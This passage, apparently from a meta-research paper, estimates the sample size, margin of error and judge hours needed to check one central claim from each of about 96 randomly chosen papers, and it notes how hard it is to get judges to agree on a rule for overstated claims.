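A proper estimate is feasible. Checking one central claim from each of about 96 randomly chosen papers would give a margin of error of ten percentage points either way. At the pace of Bai and colleagues' judges (3.35 hours per human-written repository), two independent judges per paper would take around 640 hours. Writing a rule for "too strong" that both judges apply in the same way would be harder. Lin and Liu's coders had trouble agreeing even on the simpler question of whether a paper had stated its assumptions.
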